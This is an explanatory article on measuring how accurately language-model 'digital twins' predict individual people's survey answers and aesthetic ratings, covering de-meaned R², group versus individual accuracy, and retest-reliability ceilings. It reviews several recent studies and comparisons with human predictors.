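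recovery of a part = covariance² ÷ (variance of the predicted part × variance of all the human deviations)

If the covariance is negative, they set recovery to zero, so a model gets no credit for predictions that run opposite to the actual ratings. In the film table, the group means recover 8² ÷ (8 × 16), or 50%, through the group part. Sums of squares work as well as variances here because every term covers the same twelve cells. The group means give everyone in a group the same prediction, so they recover nothing through the individual part, and their whole de-meaned R² of 50% comes from the raters' ages.

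An artificial predictor with the opposite information would use the item means and each rater's own deviations, but not the effect of age.

| | Group means | Item means plus own deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for A | 9, 5, 1 | 9, 4, 2 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| De-meaned R² | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery through the group part | 50% | 0% |
| Recovery through the individual part | 0% | 50% |

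Only the last two rows reveal that the first predictor can't tell A from B.

A researcher can check this by swapping predictions within groups. If A and B swap predictions, and C and D do the same, the group means score exactly as before, but the other predictor's individual covariance turns negative. Ahn and colleagues ran a similar check by reassigning predictions among all the participants in a study, which shows whether predictions fit the person they were made for better than they fit other participants. Reassigning them only within groups would show whether they fit that person better than others in the same group.

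The recoveries don't always add up to the de-meaned R². For example, a model might predict the group deviations at their true size but double every individual deviation. Each part would then have a recovery of 50%, for a total of 100%, but the de-meaned R² would be only 90% because the two parts are out of proportion. Ahn and colleagues also warn against adding the figures in their analysis because those figures come from separate statistical fits.

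Errors in the predicted item means can also affect de-meaned R², because the usual calculation subtracts the human item means from the predictions. If the group-mean predictor rated film 2 two points too high for everyone, its de-meaned R² would drop from 50% to 21%, even though its predicted age differences would be unchanged. Subtracting the model's own item means from its predictions avoids this. For the GPT-4.1 twins in the 19 new studies, this change raised de-meaned R² from 4.44% to 5.70%. Subtracting the human means suits someone who wants to use the predictions as they are, while subtracting the model's own means suits someone who wants to know how well the model distinguishes between people.

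### What counts as a group?

The size of the individual part depends on how the researcher groups the raters, both for A's rating and for the whole table. Grouping them by age puts 8 of the 16 units of squared deviation in the group part. Grouping them by whether they live in a city, as A and C do, puts only 2 there. Using both age and city leaves each rater in a group of one, so the group part is all 16 units and the individual part is zero.

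Some of this growth is due to chance. If a researcher divides n raters into G groups at random, the group averages will still differ, and these differences account for an average of (G − 1) ÷ (n − 1) of the squared deviations. For four raters in two groups, this is a third. For a panel of 2,058 people, it is less than half a per cent with ten groups but 24% with 500. The demographic persona from the first section contains 14 facts. Even if each fact had only two possible values, there would be 16,384 combinations, about eight for every person on the panel.

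Leaving the tested raters out of the group averages, as with the baselines, removes the element of chance. Estimating a separate effect for each fact, instead of an average for every combination, also helps. But the researcher still has to decide what counts as a group. Age and sex clearly qualify, but "people who enjoy slow films" is also a group, and a model with each rater's complete viewing history could represent almost any taste as membership of some group. A figure for individual accuracy therefore only makes sense together with the list of group facts, which the researcher should fix before looking at the results.

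The split also classifies what a model gets right regardless of the information it used. For example, a persona may leave out a person's political party but include answers that make the party obvious. If the model then correctly predicts what that person would say by predicting what a typical supporter of the party would say, its correct predictions count toward the group part, provided that party is on the researcher's list.

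### Overlapping groups and missing answers

Group facts are often correlated. Suppose A, B and C live in the city and D does not, so both young raters are city dwellers. Age alone accounts for 8 units of squared deviation, and so does city life, but together they account for only 12. If the researcher enters age first, 8 units are credited to age and the remaining 4 to city life. If city life is entered first, the credit is reversed. The 4 units of overlap can't be attributed to either fact in particular. The order doesn't change how much all the group facts explain together, which is 12 either way, but it matters for claims about one fact, such as how much a model gains from knowing someone's age.

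Missing answers can create a similar overlap between the general and individual parts. Film fans choose what they watch, so a film may be rated only by generous raters. Its high average could then reflect the quality of the film or the generosity of its raters. Estimating film averages first attributes the high ratings to the film, while estimating rater averages first attributes them to the raters. Statistical models that estimate both at once, like the one Ahn and colleagues use, reduce the problem as long as enough raters have scored both this film and others. Missing answers do less harm if they arise at random. In Twin-2K-500, for instance, each participant answered 37 of the 49 questions in the main analysis, because some questions came from experiments that showed different versions to different people.

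### How many items does each rater need?

Three films are enough to demonstrate the arithmetic but too few to measure how well a model predicts A. Even when predicted and actual deviations are unrelated, their correlation over k items varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √(k − 1), which is 0.71 for three items, 0.33 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. If a model's true correlation with a rater's deviations is around 0.2, ten items are too few to distinguish that rater from one whose deviations the model can't predict at all.

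*Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* notes that accuracy scores for a single trait, calculated down a column, are also unstable when judges assess only a few people. It mentions studies with six people and even three.

The choice of items matters too, because judges expect certain answers to go together. Cronbach reports that Crow asked judges to predict the first word a patient would miss on a vocabulary test and the highest level the patient would reach. Judges tended to expect these two results to go together. For five of the ten patients, the judges who did well on one prediction also did well on the other. For two patients, the judges who got one right tended to get the other wrong. A model may appear to predict a rater very accurately when the rater's answers fit the usual pattern, but lose that advantage once the test includes items where the rater departs from it.

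Large samples of raters make up for short tests if the researcher only wants an average. With 2,000 raters and ten items each, most of the chance variation in individual scores cancels out, and even a small average correlation can be clearly above zero. Comparing different kinds of rater is harder. An earlier study of 73 students found that people judged the personalities of attractive partners more accurately, on both the normative and distinctive parts. When Tissera and colleagues repeated the study with 547 students, the group's overall rating of a person's attractiveness was not significantly related to either kind of accuracy.

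## How well could anyone predict a person's preferences?

No model can predict every answer correctly, because people don't give the same answers every time. To judge a model's score, we need to know how high a score was possible. Researchers therefore compare the model's score with how well the person's own answers from another day match, and with how well other people guess the answers after learning something about that person.

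### What stays the same when people answer again

Rater A gave film 1 a 10, which is 2 points above the item mean of 8. Suppose A rates the film 8 a month later and the mean hasn't changed. A's deviation has fallen from +2 to 0. Perhaps A likes the film 1 point more than the average rater does, and A's mood raised the first rating by a point and lowered the second by a point.

Researchers can only guess how much of one rater's deviation on one film is lasting, but with thousands of repeated answers they can estimate the lasting share across people. They treat each deviation as a stable signal, which is the same on both occasions, plus noise.

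If the noise on the second occasion is unrelated to the noise on the first, only the stable signal can make the two answers agree. The correlation between the two sets of deviations is the retest reliability, and it equals the stable share of the variance:

retest reliability = variance of stable signal ÷ (variance of stable signal + variance of noise)

Ahn and colleagues estimated retest reliability from Twin-2K-500, whose participants answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They took 49 questions with ordered answer scales, subtracted each question's mean on each occasion, and correlated the two deviations across about 76,000 pairs of answers. The correlation was 0.612 (95% confidence interval 0.602 to 0.623), so about 61% of the variance in deviations is stable and about 39% is noise.

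A statistical model of the same answers divides both parts further:

| Source of the variance in deviations | Share |
|---|---|
| Rater's stable response to the particular item | 54.8% |
| Rater's stable general level | 6.4% |
| Change in the rater's general level between occasions | 1.3% |
| Other changes between occasions | 37.5% |

The stable differences in people's answers come mostly from how each person responds to particular questions, and much less from whether they tend to give high or low answers in general. But the 54.8% includes differences between groups as well as individual taste, because Ahn and colleagues' model has no term for the rater's group. If young people consistently like film 1 more than older people do, that difference is part of the 54.8%.

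What counts as signal or noise also depends on how long the researcher waits before asking again. The calculation counts a real change of mind within the four weeks as noise, and an answer repeated from memory to be consistent as stable signal. Park and colleagues retested their participants after two weeks and compared the results with Hout and Hastings' reliability estimates for the General Social Survey, based on interviews about two years apart. On 108 of the 131 questions in both sets, people were more consistent over two weeks than the long-term estimates suggest. The ceiling on a model's accuracy is lower when it predicts what someone will think in two years than when it predicts their answer next week.

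Reliability also varies between questions. In Twin-2K-500, people's stable responses to particular items account for 55.7% of the variance on ten questions about support for policies, and 49.7% on the 29 questions outside that task. Participants in the 19 new studies with the same panel answered only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume that their answers were as reliable as those in Twin-2K-500. If the new questions prompted more spur-of-the-moment answers, the true ceiling on accuracy in those studies would be lower.

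### Why a model can beat a person's own earlier answer

A predictor that knew only a person's stable preferences would predict their later answers better than their own earlier answers do, because the earlier answers contain noise. The person's retest score is therefore not the best possible score.

Set the total variance of the deviations to 1, so that the stable signal has a variance of 0.612 and the noise 0.388. First take an ideal predictor that knows the stable signal exactly. Its covariance with the new answer is 0.612, because the noise in the new answer is unrelated to anything the predictor knows. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

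0.612 ÷ √(0.612 × 1) = √0.612 = 0.782

Squaring this gives a de-meaned R² of 0.612. No predictor can do better, because the remaining 0.388 of the variance is noise that arises only when the person answers again.

Now use the person's earlier answer as the prediction. Its covariance with the new answer is also 0.612, since the stable signal is all they share. But its variance is 1 instead of 0.612, because it includes the earlier noise:

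0.612 ÷ √(1 × 1) = 0.612

Squaring this gives only 0.375. Any model with a de-meaned R² between 0.375 and 0.612 would therefore predict a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do, without doing anything impossible. It would need to correlate more than 0.78 with the person's stable signal. (Current digital twins fall far short of this.)

A model could reach that level of accuracy by combining many pieces of evidence. If a researcher asked a person the same question on five separate occasions and averaged the answers, most of the noise would cancel out. A model can't usually get five answers to the target question, but it can combine the person's answers to hundreds of related ones.

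| Predictor | Correlation with the new answer | De-meaned R² | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | undefined | counted as 0 | 1.00 |
| One earlier answer | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| One earlier answer, moved towards the item mean | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Average of five earlier answers | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Exact stable signal | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The squared errors in the table are relative to the error from predicting the item mean. Repeating a person's earlier answer unchanged gives an error of 2 × 0.388, or 0.78, because both answers contain noise. Multiplying the earlier answer's deviation from the item mean by 0.612 reduces the error to 0.63. This is Cronbach's rule for spreading predictions, applied to a person's own answers. If retest reliability were below 0.5, repeating the earlier answer would be worse than predicting the item mean.

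Ahn and colleagues' data fit this reasoning. An earlier answer recovers 58% of a person's stable response to particular items, close to the roughly 59% we would expect from the variance shares, 54.8 ÷ (54.8 + 37.5).

### What "85% as accurate as the person" means

Many papers divide a model's accuracy by the participants' own retest accuracy. According to Ahn and colleagues, the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study reported that its simulations reproduced people's General Social Survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This figure could be misread as meaning that the simulations captured 85% of what there is to know about each person.

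Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and the current version of their paper gives the figures needed to check this reading. The last two columns below are calculated from their hit rates on 150 survey questions.

| Predictor | Hit rate | Divided by retest | Share of the gap between most common answer and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | below 0% |
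| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from a self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from survey and interview | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75% of retest accuracy, so a figure of 85% should be compared with about 75%, not zero. The interview simulation, at 87%, closes about half the gap between the most common answer and the person's own retest. It captures real information about individuals, and the combined simulation captures more, but dividing by retest accuracy makes both look closer to complete than they are. The simulation from demographics barely improves on the most common answer, yet it could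 be described as 76% as accurate as the person.

The economic games in the same study show how misleading the ratio can be. Participants decided how to split or invest real money, and Park and colleagues measured the average error of predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.29 for the combined simulation, 0.28 for predicting the sample mean for everyone, and 0.21 for the participants' own retest. The simulation's normalised accuracy is therefore 71% and the retest's is 79%, which makes the simulation "90% as accurate as the person" and the sample mean 91% as accurate.

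The simulations did better on personality. Each trait score averages several questions, which cancels some of the noise, and the participants' retest error was only 0.30 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Predicting the sample mean gave an error of 0.65 points, as did the simulation from demographics. The combined simulation had an error of 0.47 points, about halfway between the errors for the sample mean and the retest.

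Dividing by retest accuracy also treats the retest as the ceiling, but predictions can exceed it for hit rates, just as they can for correlations. Suppose everyone answers a question at random, saying yes 80% of the time. Two answers from the same person match 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. Always predicting yes is right 80% of the time, which is 118% of retest accuracy, even though people don't differ in how likely they are to say yes.

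The highest possible hit rate on the survey questions depends on how people's inconsistency is spread across them. If people had firm answers to 59% of the questions and tossed a coin on the rest, they would give the same answer twice 79.5% of the time, and no predictor could beat that. If they instead gave their usual answer to every yes-or-no question 88.4% of the time, they would be just as consistent, but a predictor that knew their usual answers would score 88.4%. For any number of answer options, the limit is at most √0.795, or 89%, as long as the two answers are independent apart from the person's stable tendencies. The combined simulation's 72.8% is therefore between 82% and 92% of the best possible hit rate.

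A correlation should be divided by the square root of the retest correlation, which the derivation above shows is the best possible correlation. On questions with ordered answers, the combined simulation correlated 0.64 with the participants, whose own retest correlation was 0.76. The square root of 0.76 is 0.87, and dividing 0.64 by that gives about 0.73. Dividing by 0.76 itself would give 0.84, which is too high. Park and colleagues used the square root, along with a small correction for the simulation's own inconsistency, and report 0.74.

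The researchers also compared the simulations with a generic one that had no personal information, to check more directly whether they had learned anything about the person. The simulation based on demographics matched the generic one on 75% of answers and the real person on 61%. The combined simulation matched the generic one on 64% and the person on 73%. This check doesn't require assuming a ceiling, and it separates the two simulations much more clearly than the ratios of 76% and 92% do.

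Retest data are still useful for comparing groups of raters. The simulation from demographics was 7.9 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted political group than for the worst-predicted one. The gap was 5.2 points for the combined simulation, the same as the gap in the participants' own consistency. Without retest data, a researcher might attribute that 5.2-point gap to a weakness in the model, when people in some groups may answer less consistently.

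### Do other people predict a person's taste any better?

Besides asking a person the same questions twice, researchers can find out what accuracy is achievable by giving human predictors the same task as the model. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) did this with ratings of photographs in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*.

Thirty participants in their twenties, 25 of them men, each rated the same 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The photographs showed people, animals, scenes, buildings and plants. A language model then interviewed each participant in Japanese with 35 questions, such as what kinds of images give them goosebumps. Abe and colleagues set aside 45 photographs for the test and let the predictors use each participant's ratings of the other 255.

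The study compared several kinds of predictor. An image model first learned average tastes from a large set of rated photographs, then adjusted to the target person's own ratings. The full system combined this model's prediction with features proposed by a language model. To propose them, the language model studied the interview and the photographs whose ratings had been predicted worst by simple trial models built from its earlier features. Six language models made predictions without the interview and were given only 12 of the person's ratings at a time. Each participant also made predictions for five others. They studied 255 of the target person's ratings and a summary of the interview, described the person's taste in their own words, and predicted the remaining 45 ratings.

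The human predictors had the largest average error of all. They did worse than simply predicting the average rating of the other 29 participants. Abe and colleagues also made a comparison that favours people, by picking the most accurate of the five human predictors for each target after the fact:

| Predictor | Targets, out of 30, for whom it beat the best human predictor |
|---|---|
| Full system | 22 |
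| Image model | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 16 |
| Target's own second ratings | 14 |
| Average of the other 29 participants | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 |

The interview contributed little. Removing it raised the full system's mean error from 0.549 to 0.552 points. The image model alone had a mean error of 0.561, so the full system improved on it by about 2%, but without the interview the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Most of the system's accuracy came from the target person's own ratings and from what the image model had already learned about average tastes.

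The study design may underestimate how well people can predict each other's preferences. The human predictors were strangers to the people they were predicting, and they had little time. Across all sessions, each had about three hours to rate the 300 photographs, answer the interview, look through 1,275 ratings and make 225 predictions. Close friends, or strangers with more time and a reward for accuracy, might do better. The human predictors may also have exaggerated the differences between people, as some of Cronbach's judges did, which would raise their error even if they understood the target person's taste quite well.

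The full system also had a smaller error than the participants' own second ratings, made at least two weeks later. Abe and colleagues take this to suggest that AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self. The ceiling calculation suggests a simpler explanation. The difference between two ratings contains noise from both occasions, while a trained model averages out much of the noise in the ratings it learns from. If the noise follows a bell curve, a predictor that matched the person's stable taste exactly would have an average error about 29% smaller than that of the second ratings. The system could therefore miss part of someone's stable taste and still have a smaller error than their second ratings.

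The retest may also have been noisier than usual. Participants appear to have rated the 45 photographs again after predicting how five other people would rate them, which could easily have influenced their own ratings.

Beating the other participants' average is stronger evidence that the system's predictions reflected something about each person, but that may have been how harshly or generously the person rated rather than their taste in photographs. A fairer baseline would adjust the group average for each person's harshness or generosity.

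### Do people's mistakes lean towards their own taste?

Abe and colleagues suspected that the human predictors made errors because they projected their own taste onto others. For each photograph, they calculated the predictor's error (prediction minus the target's rating) and the difference in taste (predictor's own rating minus the target's rating). Each of the 30 predictors had a positive average correlation between the two, and only one predictor-target pair had a negative correlation.

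This is weaker evidence of projection than it looks, because the calculation subtracts the target's rating from both quantities. An unusually low rating from the target therefore tends to raise both, whether or not the predictor used their own taste.

The problem appears in the film table if A predicts C's ratings by averaging B's and D's, without using A's own taste. The predictions are 7.5, 5 and 2.5, and C's ratings are 7, 6 and 2, so the errors are +0.5, −1 and +0.5. A's own ratings differ from C's by +3, −2 and −1. The correlation between the errors and these differences is 0.65, even though A did not project any of A's own taste onto C.

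So the positive correlations don't establish that the human predictors were projecting, although they may well have been. To find out, a researcher could compare people's predictions for photographs that the target and the average participant rated the same but the predictor rated differently. If people project, they should predict higher ratings for the photographs they like more.

### When a person's own ratings aren't enough

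*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade et al., 2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about predicting individual taste. Five raters scored 477 paintings from 0 to 10 for beauty and for how much they liked them. About half were abstract and the rest showed recognisable scenes. For each type, the researchers trained a neural network on 140 paintings, tested it on 99 others, and repeated this ten times with different random splits.

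They trained the network in three ways: on the ratings of the person it had to predict, on the average ratings of the other four people, and on the average of all five, which it also had to predict. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual ratings across paintings.

| Ratings | One rater, trained on that rater | One rater, trained on the other four | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
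| Beauty, abstract | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Liking, abstract | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Beauty, recognisable scenes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Liking, recognisable scenes | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Bethi and colleagues conclude that predicting individual raters "is not feasible with the available data and methodology". They blame noise in the ratings, individual taste, and the small number of examples per rater.

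We can't tell from the low correlations which of these is the cause. Their evidence for noise is that the network predicts a rater poorly even after training on that rater. But it would also predict poorly if the raters had perfectly stable tastes that it failed to learn from 140 paintings. Only a second round of ratings could distinguish the two explanations.

The higher score for average ratings also doesn't show that individuals are inconsistent. Suppose a quarter of the variance in each person's ratings comes from preferences everyone shares, and the rest is individual taste or noise. Averaging five people's ratings keeps the shared quarter but cuts the variance of the rest to a fifth, from 0.75 to 0.15, so the shared part makes up 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.15), or 62.5%, of the variance in the average. A network that predicted the shared part perfectly and nothing else would correlate 0.50 with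 one person's ratings and 0.79 with the average, even if every person were completely consistent.

Comparing the first two columns is more informative. These correlations run along a row of the table, so the network can raise its score by predicting which paintings people like in general. When trained on the other four raters, the network did almost as well as when trained on the target rater, and it did better on the beauty of recognisable scenes. The individual correlations of 0.26 to 0.40 may therefore reflect mostly general accuracy, with very little that is particular to the rater.

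Abe and colleagues' image model had 255 ratings from each person, compared with 140 for Bethi and colleagues' network. Its bigger advantage was probably that it had already learned average tastes from a large set of rated photographs, so it could use each person's ratings to learn how that person differed from the average. Bethi and colleagues' network started from features developed for recognising objects, and had to learn both general and individual tastes from the same 140 ratings. Their result shows that learning preferences from scratch works badly with so few ratings, but it is little evidence of how well a model that had already learned average tastes could predict a person's taste in art.

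### Beating people at predicting the average

Some comparisons between models and people don't test how accurately either predicts an individual's preferences. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each judged 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario had about 40 ratings. They asked GPT-4.5 to estimate each scenario's average rating five times and averaged its estimates.

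GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variance in the average ratings. They were closer to the averages than any of the 555 participants' ratings. When Strimling and colleagues rounded the estimates to whole numbers, the only ratings participants could give, GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the participants. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

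The models estimated what the average American would say, while the participants gave their own opinions. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but argue that the comparison is fair because a judgement of what is appropriate is an estimate of what society considers appropriate. On that view, someone who rates reading in church as less appropriate than most people do has misjudged the norm. But that person may know what others think and disagree, or may have given a hasty answer that they would change if asked again.

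Even if we accept the argument, the result concerns only general accuracy. In the film table, predicting 8, 5 and 2 matches the item means exactly, while the raters' own scores miss them by an average of 0.67 points for B and C and 1.33 points for A and D. This predictor is more accurate than all four raters, but its predictions don't show that A likes film 1 more than D does. Likewise, GPT-4.5 gave one estimate per scenario, so its prediction would have been the same for all 555 participants.

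The models also made some odd errors in estimating average ratings. GPT-4.5 estimated that Americans would rate waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0 on average, but the actual average was 7.7. For reading in church, it estimated 2.7, but the actual average was 6.4. A model that starts from these estimates would make large errors for nearly everyone, however much information it had about the individual.

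## How much of what is particular to a person do current models predict?

On the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, no predictor could reach a de-meaned R² above about 61%, because the rest of the variation in people's deviations is noise. The dataset's digital twins score 5.28%. Ahn and colleagues calculated de-meaned R² for the models in all four of their datasets:

| Dataset | Language model | De-meaned R² | Correlation (its square root) |
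|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.28% | 0.23 |
| 19 new studies with the same panel | GPT-4.1 | 4.44% | 0.21 |
| American National Election Studies | GPT-3 | 10.77% | 0.33 |
| SocSci210 | fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 1.83% | 0.14 |

A de-meaned R² of 4.44% makes little practical difference. Suppose a researcher predicts everyone's answers using the true item means, with a typical error of 25 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting those means for each person using the twins' predictions, scaled as well as possible, would reduce the typical error to 24.4 points.

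GPT-3, the oldest model, has the highest score, probably because of the questions it had to answer. There were only four, and its predictions explained 21% of the variance in people's ideology, 19% in their party identification, 5% in their interest in politics, and 0.05% in their patriotism.

The twins predict who gives high or low answers in general better than they predict how someone responds to a particular item. In Twin-2K-500, they recover about 32% of the stable differences in people's general level, but only about 10% of their stable responses to particular items. The participants' own earlier answers recover 88% and 58%, respectively. The item-specific figures matter more because most of the stable variation is in responses to particular items. The 10% also includes whatever the model gets right about the person's group, so not all of it reflects knowledge of the individual.

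### Do the predictions fit the right people?

These scores are so low that the twins' predictions might contain no information about individuals. To check this for the 19 new studies, Ahn and colleagues randomly gave each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study.

Across 10,000 random reassignments of the predictions to people, de-meaned R² averaged 0.002% and never exceeded 0.036%, compared with 4.44% for the original assignment. The signal is therefore small but real. It could still come partly from what groups have in common, because a random reassignment usually gives people predictions made for someone of a different age, education or party.

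Simulated answers can succeed in other ways even after this shuffling, so those successes are not evidence of individual accuracy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulated answers could match the distribution of human answers, and even the average effect of an experiment, after being randomly reassigned. Correlations between personality scales can also survive reassignment. If outgoing people tend to report higher self-esteem, the twins' answers may show the same pattern, and they would still show it if each twin's complete set of answers went to the wrong person.

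### Nineteen new studies and five distortions

Peng and colleagues designed their 19 studies to resemble how social scientists might use digital twins in practice. The topics include creativity, privacy, fairness, luxury goods, news and jobs. Participants said, for example, how willing they were to share a given article on social media, or how likely they were to apply for a given job.

The correlation between twins and people averaged only 0.197, but it was positive and statistically significant for 128 of the 164 outcomes. Twins did better on social questions and personality measures than on political ones. They were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

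Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five distortions, named here as *Synthetic Personalities* lists them. The twins' answers differ too little from one another (insufficient individuation), depend too much on demographic facts (demographic stereotyping), fit some groups better than others (representation bias), shift away from people's real political views (ideological drift), and are more rational than people's answers (hyper-rationality).

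These distortions harm individual prediction in different ways. If every twin's answer to a question were too rational by the same amount, the model would get the item mean wrong but could still rank people correctly. Stereotyping damages the ranking more, because a twin that answers as a typical young Democrat will be wrong about every young Democrat who isn't typical, and individual accuracy matters most for those people.

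### Does a richer persona help?

More information about the person does improve the predictions. Ahn and colleagues compared four personas from the new studies, all with GPT-4.1 set to give its most probable answer:

| Persona | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.10% |
| 14 demographic facts | 2.19% |
| Summary of the survey record | 2.50% |
| Full survey record | 4.44% |

Predictions from the full record score about twice as high as those from the 14 demographic facts alone, but collecting it means asking each participant hundreds of questions.

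The full record's advantage over the summary depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a language model's output. The table uses a temperature of zero. At the default temperature the order reverses, with 3.69% for the summary and 3.05% for the full record. Peng and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the two. A summary that reports someone's personality scores with percentile ranks may be about as useful to the model as the hundreds of answers it is based on.

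### Why a German panel gave higher scores

*Synthetic Personalities* reports a much larger benefit from rich personas. It used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984, to build twins of 500 participants from up to 766 answers each, then tested the twins on another 183 questions. The study tried Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, which anyone can download and run on a single graphics processor.

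Like Peng and colleagues, the study calculated correlations across participants for each question, using only questions with ordered or numerical answers. With demographic facts alone, the correlation averaged between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the model and the prompt. With all the available answers, the best result was 0.590, from Qwen 3, a fairly small model. This is about three times the 0.197 from the 19 new studies.

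*Synthetic Personalities* suggests that each answer in the German panel carries more information about the individual than the personality and cognitive items in Twin-2K-500. That may be part of the explanation, but the test questions probably matter more. About two thirds of them concern migration, housing, work or income, and only seven of the 183 concern attitudes, values or personality. A model can infer a person's working hours or housing costs fairly closely from other facts about their job and household. The panel also includes many refugees and other migrants, whose answers about migration will differ sharply from those of people born in Germany. The 0.590 is impressive as a prediction of people's circumstances but weak evidence that a model could predict their tastes as well.

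The study did find a sign that the personas supply information about the individual. It ranked the test questions by how often Qwen 3 answered them correctly with no persona. Using the full persona instead of demographics raised accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points on the easiest third of questions, but by 8.6 points on the hardest third, where the person's answer was often not the obvious one.

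Models predicted more accurately when given the original questions and answers instead of a prose summary, at least with the fullest personas, though the correlations hardly changed. Summaries lose detail, as when one participant chose "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take attention away from her, and the summary included only that she does not react annoyed. Having the model reason before answering raised the correlation by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, but not for Ministral 3. It also made Qwen 3 about 21 times slower.

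### Newer models and other prompts

A more capable model doesn't necessarily predict individuals better. Ahn and colleagues' comparison for the 19 new studies includes several models that received the full persona and answered at the default temperature:

| Model | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.05% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.81% |
| GPT-5 | 2.19% |

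The newer Gemini model scored lower than the older one, and GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.1. Setting the temperature to zero raised GPT-4.1's score to 4.44%, which helped more than switching to any of the other models. This makes sense because randomness in the predictions adds noise. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step raised its score from 3.05% to 3.86% at the default temperature but lowered it slightly at zero. In Twin-2K-500, scores ranged from 3.87% to 6.21% across models and prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest.

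The training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant may be one obstacle to predicting individuals. On a benchmark by Binz and colleagues, cited in *Synthetic Personalities*, this training made models match human behaviour less closely, and giving a chat model a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals. The same group's Centaur model scored only 0.20% with the summary persona in the new studies, although it might seem a better starting point because the group trained it on more than 10 million choices from psychology experiments. Peng and colleagues caution that the low score may be due to the older Llama model on which Centaur is built, or to how they formatted their questions.

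Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested somewhat newer models on a Dutch household panel. They built personas from what people had answered before 2023 and had the models predict what the same people answered later. One of their two tests covered the panel's regular questionnaires on subjects such as health, religion, politics and personality, with 500 respondents. These are the hit rates:

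| Persona | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | not tested | not tested |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| The same, plus the earlier answers closest in meaning to the question | 53.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% |

Together, everything Jia and colleagues told GPT-5.4 about a person raised its hit rate by 5.3 points, and more than half of that gain came from background facts. The gain may overstate how much the model learned about individuals. Without a persona, the model has to predict which answer is common, and it may be wrong. Background facts could correct some of these errors without doing much to distinguish one respondent from another. Comparing the model's hit rate with that of always choosing the actual most common answer would settle this, but the paper does not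 include that comparison.

Their other measures gave similar results. The personas brought the overall distribution of answers much closer to the human one, but they did not reproduce which respondents resemble each other. Jia and colleagues clustered the people by their real answers and the personas by their predicted answers, then compared the two groupings. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, eleven of the twelve combinations of model and persona scored 0.011 or less, and the other scored 0.133. The personas were also least accurate for respondents with unusual patterns of answers.

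### Fine-tuning on human answers

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new examples, in this case real people's survey answers. It might help when twins answer too much alike. Ahn and colleagues compared two twins that other teams had fine-tuned with the original models. Recovery here is measured in percentage points of the variance in people's deviations.

| Twin | Spread of predictions, relative to people's answers | Recovery of responses to particular items |
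|---|---|---|
| New studies, original GPT-4.1 | 63% | 4.31 |
| New studies, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | 93% | 1.71 |
| Twin-2K-500, original GPT-4.1-mini | 58% | 5.67 |
| Twin-2K-500, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini | 72% | 0.52 |

After fine-tuning, the twins' predictions in the new studies varied almost as much as people's answers, but they fitted the individuals less well. A researcher who looked only at the spread would have judged the fine-tuning a success. Under Cronbach's formula for squared error, widening the spread from 63% to 93% of the spread in people's answers raises the error from about 15% to about 50% above that of predicting the item mean, even if the correlation stays at 0.197.

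Fine-tuning didn't improve the averages either. In the new studies, the typical gap between the model's item means and the human ones grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. In Ahn and colleagues' breakdown for those studies, only the prediction of people's general level improved, with recovery rising from 1.55 to 2.22 points.

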